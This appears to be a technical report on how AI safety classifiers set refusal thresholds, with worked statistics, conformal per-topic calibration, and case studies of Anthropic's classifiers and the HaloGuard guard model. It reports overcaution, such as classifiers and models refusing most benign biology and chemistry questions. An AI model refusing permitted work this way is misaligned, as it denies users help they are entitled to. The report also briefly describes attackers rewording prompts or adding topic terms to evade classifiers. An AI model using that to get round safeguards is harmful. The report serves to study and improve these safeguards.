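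In other fields, a single threshold has also worked much better for some groups than for others. *CHOIR* (2026) predicts a range of injury severity for drivers in car crashes. With a single threshold, the range included the true outcome for 94.7% of baseline drivers but for only 37% to 62% of drivers in the smaller safety groups. The threshold suited the population it came from, which was 82% uninjured.

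### Two topics and one threshold

Suppose that every score has the following form:

- Benign prompt: *s* = *b* + ε
- Harmful prompt: *s* = *b* + *d* + ε

Here *b* is the topic offset, and the separation *d* is how much higher a harmful prompt scores on average than a benign one on the same topic. The noise ε is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each prompt, so *b* and *d* are in units of the noise's standard deviation. Φ(*z*) is the probability that such a draw falls below *z*.

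Let the offset be 0 for general prompts and 2 for chemistry prompts, and let *d* be 3 in both topics.

Within a pair, the harmful prompt scores higher if *d* plus its noise exceeds the benign prompt's noise. The difference between two independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of √2, so this happens with probability Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98. The offset has no effect because both prompts share it. The classifier therefore ranks about 98% of pairs correctly in each topic.

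If each topic instead has its own threshold τ, a benign prompt passes when *b* + ε ≤ τ, which has probability Φ(τ − *b*). Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, passing 95% of benign prompts requires a threshold 1.645 above the offset *b*, which is 1.645 for general prompts and 3.645 for chemistry. The system catches a harmful prompt when *b* + *d* + ε > τ, which has probability Φ(*b* + *d* − τ). This equals Φ(3 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) ≈ 0.91 in both topics.

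If the company must use a single threshold and 95% of benign prompts must pass in both topics, τ has to be at least 1.645 for general prompts and at least 3.645 for chemistry, so the lowest permitted value is 3.645. Nothing changes for chemistry, but the catch rate for general prompts falls to Φ(0 + 3 − 3.645) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26. The share of benign general prompts that pass rises to 99.99%, far above the required 95%.

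*When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) describes the same problem with a threshold shared by several sites with different data. A global threshold that protects every site must be at least as strict as the strictest site threshold. In the paper's experiment, this rule produced no violations but was so conservative (a 67-fold "stretch") that the method uses separate site thresholds in practice.

The company could instead require only that 95% of benign prompts pass on average. If 90% of benign traffic is general and 10% is chemistry, the threshold must satisfy

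0.9 × Φ(τ) + 0.1 × Φ(τ − 2) = 0.95.

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but it can be solved by trial and error. At τ = 1.645, the left side is 0.9 × 0.950 + 0.1 × 0.361 = 0.891, which is too low. At τ = 2.27, it is 0.9 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.606 = 0.950. This threshold meets the average constraint, but only about 61% of benign chemistry prompts pass. The catch rate is Φ(3 − 2.27) ≈ 0.77 for general prompts and Φ(5 − 2.27) ≈ 0.997 for chemistry prompts.

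| Rule | Topic | Threshold | Benign pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, 95% in each topic | General | 1.645 | 95% | 91% |
| | Chemistry | 3.645 | 95% | 91% |
| One threshold, 95% in each topic | General | 3.645 | 99.99% | 26% |
| | Chemistry | 3.645 | 95% | 91% |
| One threshold, 95% on average | General | 2.27 | 99% | 77% |
| | Chemistry | 2.27 | 61% | 99.7% |

Under the average constraint, chemistry accounts for a tenth of benign traffic but nearly four fifths of the wrongly refused prompts. A rarer topic would have an even larger share of its benign prompts refused because it has less influence on the threshold. If chemistry were 1% of traffic, τ would drop to about 1.70 and only 38% of benign chemistry prompts would pass.

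The usual summary figures show little of this. If harmful prompts are also 90% general and 10% chemistry, the AUROC is about 0.96. A developer who saw that figure and an average benign pass rate of 95% would probably be satisfied.

More generally, if one threshold has to let 95% of benign prompts pass in every topic, a topic whose offset is Δ below the highest has a catch rate of Φ(*d* − Δ − 1.645). Each unit of offset difference therefore cancels a unit of separation. With *d* = 3, the catch rate stays above 80% only if Δ is below about 0.5.

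### Offset and overlap

If both offsets are instead 0 and *d* is reduced to 1, the threshold for a 95% benign pass rate is 1.645 in both topics, and the catch rate is Φ(1 − 1.645) ≈ 0.26. General prompts had the same catch rate under the strict single threshold, because the offset difference of 2 reduced their separation from 3 to an effective 1.

The cause is different here, though. Both topics already have the threshold they would get on their own, so separate thresholds can't help. Catching 91% of harmful prompts requires lowering τ to −0.355, where only 36% of benign prompts pass.

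A low catch rate at a fixed benign pass rate can have two causes. One is offset, where the scores separate benign from harmful prompts within each topic but run higher on some topics than on others. The other is overlap, where benign and harmful prompts on the same topic get similar scores. A separate threshold for each topic can correct an offset, but reducing overlap requires a better scoring method.

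Within-pair accuracy distinguishes the two examples, since it is 98% in the one with an offset and Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76% in the one with overlap. *Gate AI* uses a different check. It finds a separate threshold for each source of test prompts, so that every source would have the same false-positive rate. If these thresholds are close together, one global threshold suits all the sources, but if they are far apart, it is badly set for some of them. The thresholds would be 2 apart in the example with an offset and identical with pure overlap, so this check detects offsets but not overlap.

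Li draws a similar distinction between a threshold that is in the wrong place and a classifier that can't reach the required performance at any threshold. A different threshold would have fixed one of the three language-model configurations that automated the fewest correct decisions, but the other two were limited by the classifier.

Overlap can also be confined to one group. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tests a detector that identifies faulty machines by their sound, using one threshold for several machine types. Nearly all the violations of the error limit came from valves, where the detector's AUROC was 0.545, barely better than guessing. A separate threshold for valves could keep the errors within the limit, but only by making the detector nearly useless for valves.

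In the two-topic model, *d* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-positive rate), where *z* is the inverse of Φ. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 54.5% of harmful queries and 74.8% of benign ones. This gives *d* = 0.11 − 0.67 = −0.56, meaning that Claude treated benign queries as more dangerous than harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of harmful queries and 54.7% of benign ones, so its *d* is about zero.

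But the formula assumes the offsets are the same for benign and harmful queries. If the benign queries came from more alarming fields, an offset could produce the same result even with a positive *d* in every field. *SciHazard* concludes that discrimination between harmful and benign content is at or below chance, but confirming that would require a test on matched pairs.

### Anthropic's chemistry classifiers

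Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented real example. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on synthetic prompts and replies generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the assistant's output as it is generated. In the version discussed here, both targeted help with chemical weapons.

The researchers tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safeguards) while staying within three limits on false positives. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. All three limits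 apply to averages over many topics, and none is specific to chemistry.

The resulting system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, and its refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded assistant's. Its error rate on chemistry questions rose sharply with difficulty. It flagged 1.50% of those in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark.

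If the noise has the same spread on both sets, these rates imply that the average MMLU question is 2.17 standard deviations below the threshold and the average GPQA question is 0.64 below it. The difference is about 1.5, not much less than the offset of 2 in the worked example. Both sets are about chemistry, so a separate threshold for chemistry would not remove this difference.

Ordinary users ask easier questions than those in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The assistant itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct. The researchers describe the conversations as benign, but their filter checked only whether a conversation was about chemistry.

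Sharma and colleagues also compared classifiers of different sizes at a fixed level of robustness to attacks. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions in both MMLU and GPQA. The researchers conclude that the high rate on GPQA mainly reflects the classifier's limited capability and should fall as models improve. This is plausible, but they held robustness at 20%, far below the 95% of attacks that the full system blocked. The result also doesn't show which of the two causes was responsible. A larger classifier might separate harmful from benign chemistry better, which would reduce overlap, or just stop giving high scores to difficult chemistry, which would reduce the offset. Either change would lower the false-positive rate at a fixed catch rate.

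### Newer figures from the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. The system then adds the two scores, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, to get a final score. Because the probe doesn't refuse conversations itself, its threshold can be low without annoying users. The decision to refuse still depends on one score for all topics.

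Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a system that flagged 0.05% of queries while running in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Measured against 0.073%, the drop is about a third. Even this comparison is rough because the systems guarded different Claude models, but most of the improvement over 0.38% evidently came from something other than the new design. Stricter calibration is one possible cause, since the researchers generally set the thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat.

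The researchers give no false-positive rate for chemistry. The average refusal rate is a poor guide to it, because if graduate-level chemistry made up 0.1% of traffic, the system could refuse half of it and still have an average refusal rate of 0.05%. They do report that when they set the probe and two guard models to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining the probe with a guard model may have reduced that difference, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

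### A low average with nearly all biology blocked

The average rate at which classifiers flag requests can be far from the rate in one topic. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

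Outside tests found the same pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals of ordinary medical exam questions and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease, though external testing could not determine whether the biology classifier was responsible.

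A pseudonymous test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives the clearest breakdown by subject. It used 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but it blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry and all 15 in high-school biology. It blocked 11 of 15 in virology, though the four-question difference from high-school biology could be chance. An older Claude model answered all 120 questions. The test is small and informal, but a gap between 0 out of 45 and 15 out of 15 can't be due to chance. Fable 5 blocked none of the computer security questions, which seems to conflict with the result from Vals AI, but a classifier may treat exam questions about security very differently from the tasks that Vals AI used.

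Anthropic set this threshold deliberately because it judged that the possible harm from misuse in biology justified many false positives. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from blocking less. A month later, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1.

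### Where the model's assumptions break

The two-topic model assumes that benign prompts should pass at the same rate in every topic. A company that cares only about the total damage from its errors might disagree, because harmful requests may be more common or more damaging in chemistry. A single threshold could then be right, but only if the offset matched those differences. In the worked example, each unit of score multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by *e*³. At any score, an offset of 2 therefore makes the evidence of harm *e*⁶, or about 400, times weaker for a chemistry prompt than for a general one. A single threshold would be justified only if the odds of harm before scoring, multiplied by the ratio of the damage from a miss to the damage from a false alarm, were about 400 times higher in chemistry.

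In the model, the noise also has the same spread in every topic, but real scores may vary more in some topics than in others. Suppose benign chemistry prompts had the same average score as general ones but twice the spread. A threshold of 1.645 would then refuse about 21% of them, even though their offset is zero. Unequal spread could explain part of the difference between MMLU and GPQA. A separate chemistry threshold of 3.29 would restore the 95% pass rate, but with *d* = 3 and the same doubled spread for harmful prompts, the catch rate would be only 44%. A wider spread can therefore raise the false-positive rate as an offset would, but a separate threshold does not fully solve the problem because benign and harmful scores also overlap more.

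The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters more as the permitted false-positive rate gets smaller. At α = 0.1%, the limit Cunningham and colleagues used, the threshold is 3.09 above the offset and a separation of 3 gives a catch rate of 46%, compared with 91% at α = 5%. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and at such low rates a few strange benign prompts can determine the threshold. The quantile rule would still give the promised pass rate because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but the catch rates in the worked example would no longer apply.

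The rule depends on the mix of traffic staying the same. If chemistry grew from 10% to 30% of benign prompts while τ stayed at 2.27, the average benign pass rate would fall from 95% to about 87%, even though the classifier would treat each prompt as before. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* traces violations of its error limits to the same cause, since its test data contained more of the difficult groups than its calibration data did. A constraint within each topic is unaffected by shifts between topics, but it can still fail if the prompts within a topic change. Attackers can also rewrite harmful prompts to get lower scores, which reduces the catch rate without visibly changing the benign pass rate.

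Finally, the noise in the two prompts' scores is probably correlated, because the prompts share much of their wording and an odd phrase that raises one score will probably raise the other. If the correlation is ρ, within-pair accuracy becomes Φ(*d*/√(2(1 − ρ))). With *d* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it is about 99%, slightly higher than in the example with *d* = 3. But the catch rate at a 95% pass rate is still only 26%, even with a separate threshold for each topic, because most of the variation now lies between pairs on the same topic. High within-pair accuracy therefore shows that something shared by both prompts is moving the scores, but not that it is the topic.

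## The case for separate thresholds

If a classifier scores benign chemistry prompts too high but still ranks them below harmful ones, a company can fix the problem by setting a higher threshold for chemistry, without changing the classifier. Separate thresholds could also work for different languages, groups of users, or components of a system that combines several classifiers.

The case for separate thresholds has to draw on work about guard models, phishing filters, voice commands and surgical video, because no group of researchers defends the position as a whole. Most of that work had other aims.

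Setting a separate threshold for each topic takes less work than retraining the classifier and affects fewer prompts. Retraining usually requires new harmful examples and can change scores on every topic, so a company has to test everything again. Raising the threshold for chemistry, for example, requires only benign examples and affects only chemistry prompts. Separate thresholds also work on a classifier that the company can't retrain, such as one it rents from another firm, as long as the classifier returns a score.

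### How to set a threshold for each group

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the groups and a rule that assigns every prompt to one of them. The rule might be a topic classifier, a language detector or the type of account.
2. Score a calibration set of *n* benign prompts from each group. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the group's threshold τ at the *k*-th score, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of benign prompts that the company is willing to refuse.
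3. Assign each new prompt to a group, score it, and refuse it if the score exceeds that group's threshold.

The second step is the quantile rule from the two-topic example, where separate thresholds raised the catch rate for general prompts from 26% to 91%.

A valid, finite threshold requires at least 19 benign prompts in a group at α = 5%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. With only 10 prompts at α = 5%, for example, *k* is 11, and there is no eleventh score. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), which uses the same rule to decide when to override a robot's usual instructions, sets the threshold to infinity in such cases, so the robot keeps its usual instructions, which is a cautious default. In a refusal classifier, an infinite threshold would let every harmful prompt in the group through, so a company needs another fallback.

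### What the conformal guarantee covers

Statisticians call this procedure group-conditional conformal calibration. It guarantees that, for every group *g*,

P(*s*(*X*) > τ for group *g* | *X* is benign and belongs to *g*) ≤ α.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new benign prompt and the calibration prompts were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this assumption. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, and the system refuses the prompt only if its score lands above the *k*-th. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 5%, 50 of the 1,001 places lead to refusal, so the probability of refusal is just under 5%, and ties can only lower it.

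This argument does not depend on what the scores mean, so the guarantee holds even for a useless classifier. It no longer holds if benign prompts change after calibration. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark, and the same thresholds gave rates of 16% to 20% on another.

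The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. The true false-positive rate for a threshold set from any one of them may be higher or lower. With 1,000 calibration prompts, it falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of draws. With 100 prompts, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports this variation in a system that checks surgical videos for a safety view. Group-wise conformal calibration removed most of the excess errors on videos that experts disputed, but the calibrated system still exceeded at least one group's limit in 19% to 32% of repeated calibrations. A stricter rule gave more assurance about the particular system in use but confirmed fewer good videos in time.

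Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested the basic rule on phishing emails. They treated all legitimate email as a single group and explicitly say that their guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, though it would if they repeated the calibration within each one. They express the rule as a p-value,

*p*(*x*) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at or above *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1),

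and flag an email when *p*(*x*) ≤ α. If 12 of 1,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as a new one, *p* is 13/1,001, or 1.3%, so the filter flags the new email at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

The researchers aimed for a 1% false-positive rate. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a threshold tuned on ordinary validation data flagged 4.0% of the legitimate ones. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced this to 0.8%, and the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

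GPT-4o did much worse because it gave only ten different scores. The rule could select only from widely spaced thresholds, and the one it selected flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of the bad ones. When the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three scores per email, they got 105 different scores and caught 73.2% of the bad ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A company that wants separate thresholds therefore needs a score with many possible values.

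### Evidence that one cutoff fits badly

*SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the best cutoff for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 was about 0.1, so the customary 0.5 can be a bad choice. The benchmark covers English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia, but the researchers varied one cutoff for each model and did not fit one for each language. Moving the cutoff doesn't always help. In the same experiment, Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, flagged too many prompts at almost any cutoff.

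*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (ICLR 2025) provides more direct evidence that the right cutoff varies. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks to see whether the guards' confidence matched their accuracy. When a guard labels prompts with 90% confidence, 90% of those labels should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is ideal.

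The guards were generally overconfident, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Their expected calibration error (ECE) depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% on XSTest and 33.4% on Aegis. WildGuard had 5.0% on XSTest and 12.0% on Aegis, but 33.8% on an OpenAI moderation dataset. ECE doesn't show whether a guard flags too much or too little, and some of the gap may come from disputed labels. But a predicted probability of 0.5 evidently corresponds to different actual rates of harmful content on different benchmarks.

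The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which can't solve this problem. Let *z* be the guard's log-odds that a prompt is harmful. Temperature scaling divides *z* by a positive constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*/*T*)).

Setting *T* = 2 lowers the probability for a prompt with *z* = 2 from 0.88 to 0.73, and for a prompt with *z* = 1 from 0.73 to 0.62. Both predictions become less confident, but the first prompt still ranks higher, as it would for any *T*. At a cutoff of 0.5, no decision changes, because *p* exceeds 0.5 exactly when *z* is positive. At any other cutoff, changing *T* has the same effect as moving a global threshold. A single temperature also shrinks the topic offset and the separation between benign and harmful prompts by the same factor, so the offset remains as much of a problem as before.

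Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which does change the guard's decisions. It measures the guard's verdict on a blank prompt and subtracts that bias from every other verdict. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction is equivalent to lowering its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.095. That is very close to the best cutoff in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, although the two methods are unrelated.

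This shift reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE from 13.9% to 8.0% on XSTest and from 33.4% to 26.3% on Aegis, but raised it from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat and from 13.9% to 28.3% on the OpenAI dataset. We would expect such mixed results if each dataset needed its own correction. However, the datasets differ in labelling policy as well as topic, so the results don't show how much the right threshold varies between topics under a single policy.

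Variation between languages is easier to see because the same requests can be translated. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that identify what a user wants a voice assistant to do and act alone only when they are confident enough. With a cutoff of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna acted alone on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. The cutoff that kept its errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across 51 languages. Some of that range must be noise, since there were only 150 requests per language.

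Separate thresholds did not make the languages equal, though. With a larger sample and each language's threshold fitted to the same 5% error rate, the three systems tested still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language.

### Thresholds for components

Systems that combine several classifiers face the same problem, since a score of 0.7 may mean different things from different classifiers. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, built a detector called BAGEL from nine copies of a small guard, each trained on a different dataset. For each copy, they found the threshold τ with the highest F1 on held-out data and replaced the copy's probability *p* with *p* − τ + 0.5, which moved every copy's threshold to 0.5. For each new prompt, BAGEL picks several copies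 at random, averages their adjusted scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.5.

This is equivalent to comparing the chosen copies' average unadjusted probability with their average threshold. The adjustment therefore matters when BAGEL uses a different subset of copies for each prompt. If it uses all nine every time, the adjustment amounts to one global threshold.

With five copies, BAGEL had an F1 of 0.757 on datasets it had not trained on, compared with 0.717 for ShieldGemma 2B. But it missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of benign ones, whereas ShieldGemma missed 43% and flagged 7%. BAGEL's F1 was higher because about four fifths of the test prompts were malicious. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.886 on such a set. At least 19% of the benign prompts imitated jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms. Hassan and colleagues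 did not test BAGEL without the adjustment, so its results don't show whether separate thresholds helped.

### Prompts in the wrong group

A topic classifier also makes mistakes, and these can lead to many wrong decisions when thresholds are far apart. In the two-topic example, a harmful general prompt that the system mistakes for chemistry has a 26% chance of refusal instead of 91%. If this happened to one in ten harmful general prompts, the overall catch rate for general prompts would fall to about 85%. If the system mistook benign chemistry prompts for general ones, only 36% of them would pass.

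The conformal guarantee still holds in a limited sense despite such mistakes. If the company uses the same topic classifier to sort its calibration prompts, each threshold already reflects the classifier's usual mistakes, and at least 95% of the benign prompts labelled "chemistry" will pass. The share may be lower among benign prompts that are really about chemistry.

Attackers could also cause mistakes deliberately. Someone asking for help with fraud might add chemistry terms to get the higher threshold, which works if the added words raise the threshold more than they raise the score. One defence is to group prompts by something the user can't change by rewording, such as the product the prompt came through. Another is to apply the lower threshold whenever the topic is uncertain, though this increases over-refusal.

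A system can also avoid relying on a single assignment. An optional version of BAGEL uses a small language model to predict which copy suits a prompt best, then averages that copy's score with the scores of randomly chosen copies. With one copy, the prediction raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.747. Adding two random copies, which Hassan and colleagues describe as a safety net for wrong predictions, raised it to 0.772. A company could average the thresholds of several topics in the same way, weighted by how likely each topic is. It would then have to recalibrate the combined rule, and the guarantee would apply to the average over all prompts instead of to each topic.

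### How many benign prompts each group needs

A rare topic may have very few benign prompts, and zero refusals in a small sample is weak evidence that the refusal rate is low. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* benign prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate. Zero refusals in 30 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level, a company needs 299 prompts without a refusal, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

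Even a good classifier could easily fail that test. If its true refusal rate is 0.5%, the chance of no refusals in 299 prompts is only 22%. With one refusal, the company would need 473 prompts to reach the same conclusion, and with two it would need 628.

The number of benign prompts required also grows with the number of groups. A hundred topics would need about 30,000, and dividing each topic into ten languages would raise the total to 300,000. People would have to confirm that every prompt was benign. If the company wants 95% confidence that all hundred topics are below 1% at once, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the requirement to about 760 prompts per topic.

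A company can also choose a stricter threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate is within the limit. The table shows how much this lowers the catch rate at α = 5%. The catch rates assume normally distributed scores and a separation of 3, as in the two-topic example.

| Benign prompts in the group | Scores above τ, basic rule | Scores above τ, stricter rule | Average catch rate, stricter rule |
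|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | 74% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 79% |
| 300 | 14 | 8 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 89% |

The basic rule catches about 90% in every row, so at α = 5%, a few hundred prompts per group are enough for the extra assurance to reduce the catch rate only a little. At α = 1%, a few hundred are too few, because with 299 prompts the stricter rule has to put the threshold at the highest benign score. It then catches about 55% on average, compared with 75% if the company knew the right threshold exactly.

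Yao and colleagues encountered both problems. When they fitted thresholds to a 5% error rate, the error on new requests averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the individual fits exceeded the target. When they instead required statistical proof that a language's threshold met the target, they succeeded more than half the time on only two of the three systems, and only with at least 300 labelled requests per language.

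The simplest solution is to use coarser groups. A company with 40 benign prompts on toxicology and 60 on pharmacology could combine them, which works well if the two have similar offsets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) arranges groups in a hierarchy and drops any with too little calibration data. Its results are also a reason for caution about separate thresholds in general. The method kept error rates within groups lower than a standard global threshold did, but mainly because it answered fewer questions. When the researchers tuned the global threshold to answer the same number, it controlled the groups' error rates about as well.

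The company can also pool data across topics. If topics differ only in their average score, it can estimate the spread around that average from all its benign prompts and use the small sample only for the topic's average, which is much easier to measure than an extreme quantile. With normally distributed scores, estimating the 95% quantile directly takes about 4.5 times as many prompts for the same precision, so a topic with 30 benign prompts could have a threshold about as precise as one fitted directly to 130. Estimating the 99% quantile directly takes about 14 times as many. However, the conformal guarantee no longer applies to pooled thresholds, and if a topic's scores are more spread out than the others', the system will refuse too many of its benign prompts.

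### Different thresholds for different users

With separate thresholds, the system can answer one person and refuse another whose prompt got the same score. This looks unfair, particularly if the groups are based on language or nationality. A user might reasonably ask why the system refuses a request in English that it would answer in Thai, and a malicious user could exploit the difference by translating the request.

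A global threshold also treats people differently, though less visibly. If a classifier scores benign Thai prompts higher than benign English ones, Thai speakers face more refusals for equally innocent requests. Separate thresholds give everyone with a benign request the same chance of an answer. Grouping prompts by topic also avoids most of the objection about unequal treatment, since everyone who asks about a topic is treated the same.

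But an equal benign pass rate doesn't mean equal protection. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using hateful and harmless messages that shared words. More capable systems separated the two better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. A separate threshold could let such a system pass 95% of harmless Arabic messages, but it would then catch little more than 5% of the hateful ones. The researchers warn that anyone who looks only at false positives may conclude that a system is fairest to the language it understands least. A company that adopts separate thresholds should therefore publish both the catch rate and the benign pass rate for each group, which requires harmful test prompts in every group.

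## The case for training on contrastive pairs

When a classifier gives benign and harmful prompts similar scores, as happened in Arabic, the remedy is to change the scores themselves. This can be done by training the classifier on contrastive pairs, so that alarming words no longer predict the label.

Training on contrastive pairs should discourage a classifier from relying on single words. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and "malware" appears in 5% of the harmful ones but only 0.1% of the benign ones. The word is then 50 times more common in harmful prompts, so a classifier would rarely be wrong to flag a training prompt that contains it. If every harmful prompt containing "malware" had a benign counterpart that also contained it, the word would be about equally common in both classes. Flagging it would no longer help, and the classifier would have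 to learn from other differences within each pair.

Partial coverage helps much less. If only a tenth of those harmful prompts had counterparts, "malware" would appear in 0.6% of benign prompts and still be about eight times more common in harmful ones. A developer therefore needs counterparts for nearly every kind of harmful request, not just a few well-known words.

If the training works, one global threshold may be enough, and the company would not need a topic classifier or a calibration set for each topic. The early work on film reviews is also encouraging, because adding the revised reviews to the training data largely fixed the same problem.

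### HaloGuard's paired training data

Astroware AI applied this idea on a large scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard model in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. About 35% of the prompts are harmful, 48% are benign but close to a harmful request, and 17% are ordinary.

The developers started from a "constitution" of 46 policies, which they divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of the 46 policies, 29 concern harmful behaviour and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and creative writing. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the phrases it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared phrases include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate requests include fire investigation and fire science education.

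Every harmful subcategory has a benign counterpart, and a missing one stops the build. A pair has three properties:

- Both prompts are on the same topic.
- The benign prompt keeps the alarming vocabulary where possible.
- A legitimate purpose replaces the harmful one.

The developers allowed nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. They based each counterpart on four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. Using a search-based check during development, they found and corrected errors in about 3% of these references.

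Other checks look for mistakes that would teach the guard the wrong boundary between benign and harmful prompts. They test whether each label fits its prompt, rewrite or reject benign prompts that now contain dangerous instructions, and remove refusals by the language models that wrote or translated the prompts. In one case, a model replied in Swahili that it would not translate a prompt, and the pipeline stored that refusal as a harmless example.

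In a trial on harmful prompts in Amharic, a model that checked whether translations kept their original intent rejected 29 out of 30, although manual review found them accurate. The developers turned that check off for several African languages.

They also kept both members of a pair, with all their translations and disguised versions, in the same data split. Otherwise the guard could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its benign counterpart, and the test would partly measure topic recognition.

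### Why the benchmark gain can't be credited to the pairs

The 0.8B model averaged an F1 of 90.9 across seven English benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0 and has about nine times as many parameters. The 4B model averaged about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for it (3.5% false positives and 9.6% false negatives, or 4.7% and 7.7%), so it isn't clear which kind of error the larger model reduced.

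The table compares the 0.8B model's F1 on each benchmark with that of the best competing guard.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | Best other guard | Training split in HaloGuard's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | Yes |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | No |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | No |
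| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | Yes |

These are strong results for such a small model, but they don't show that the pairs caused them. To test that, the developers would need to run an ablation, training the same model without the pairs and comparing the two. The published comparison includes only the finished guard and other developers' guards, which differ from it in base model, training data and labelling policy.

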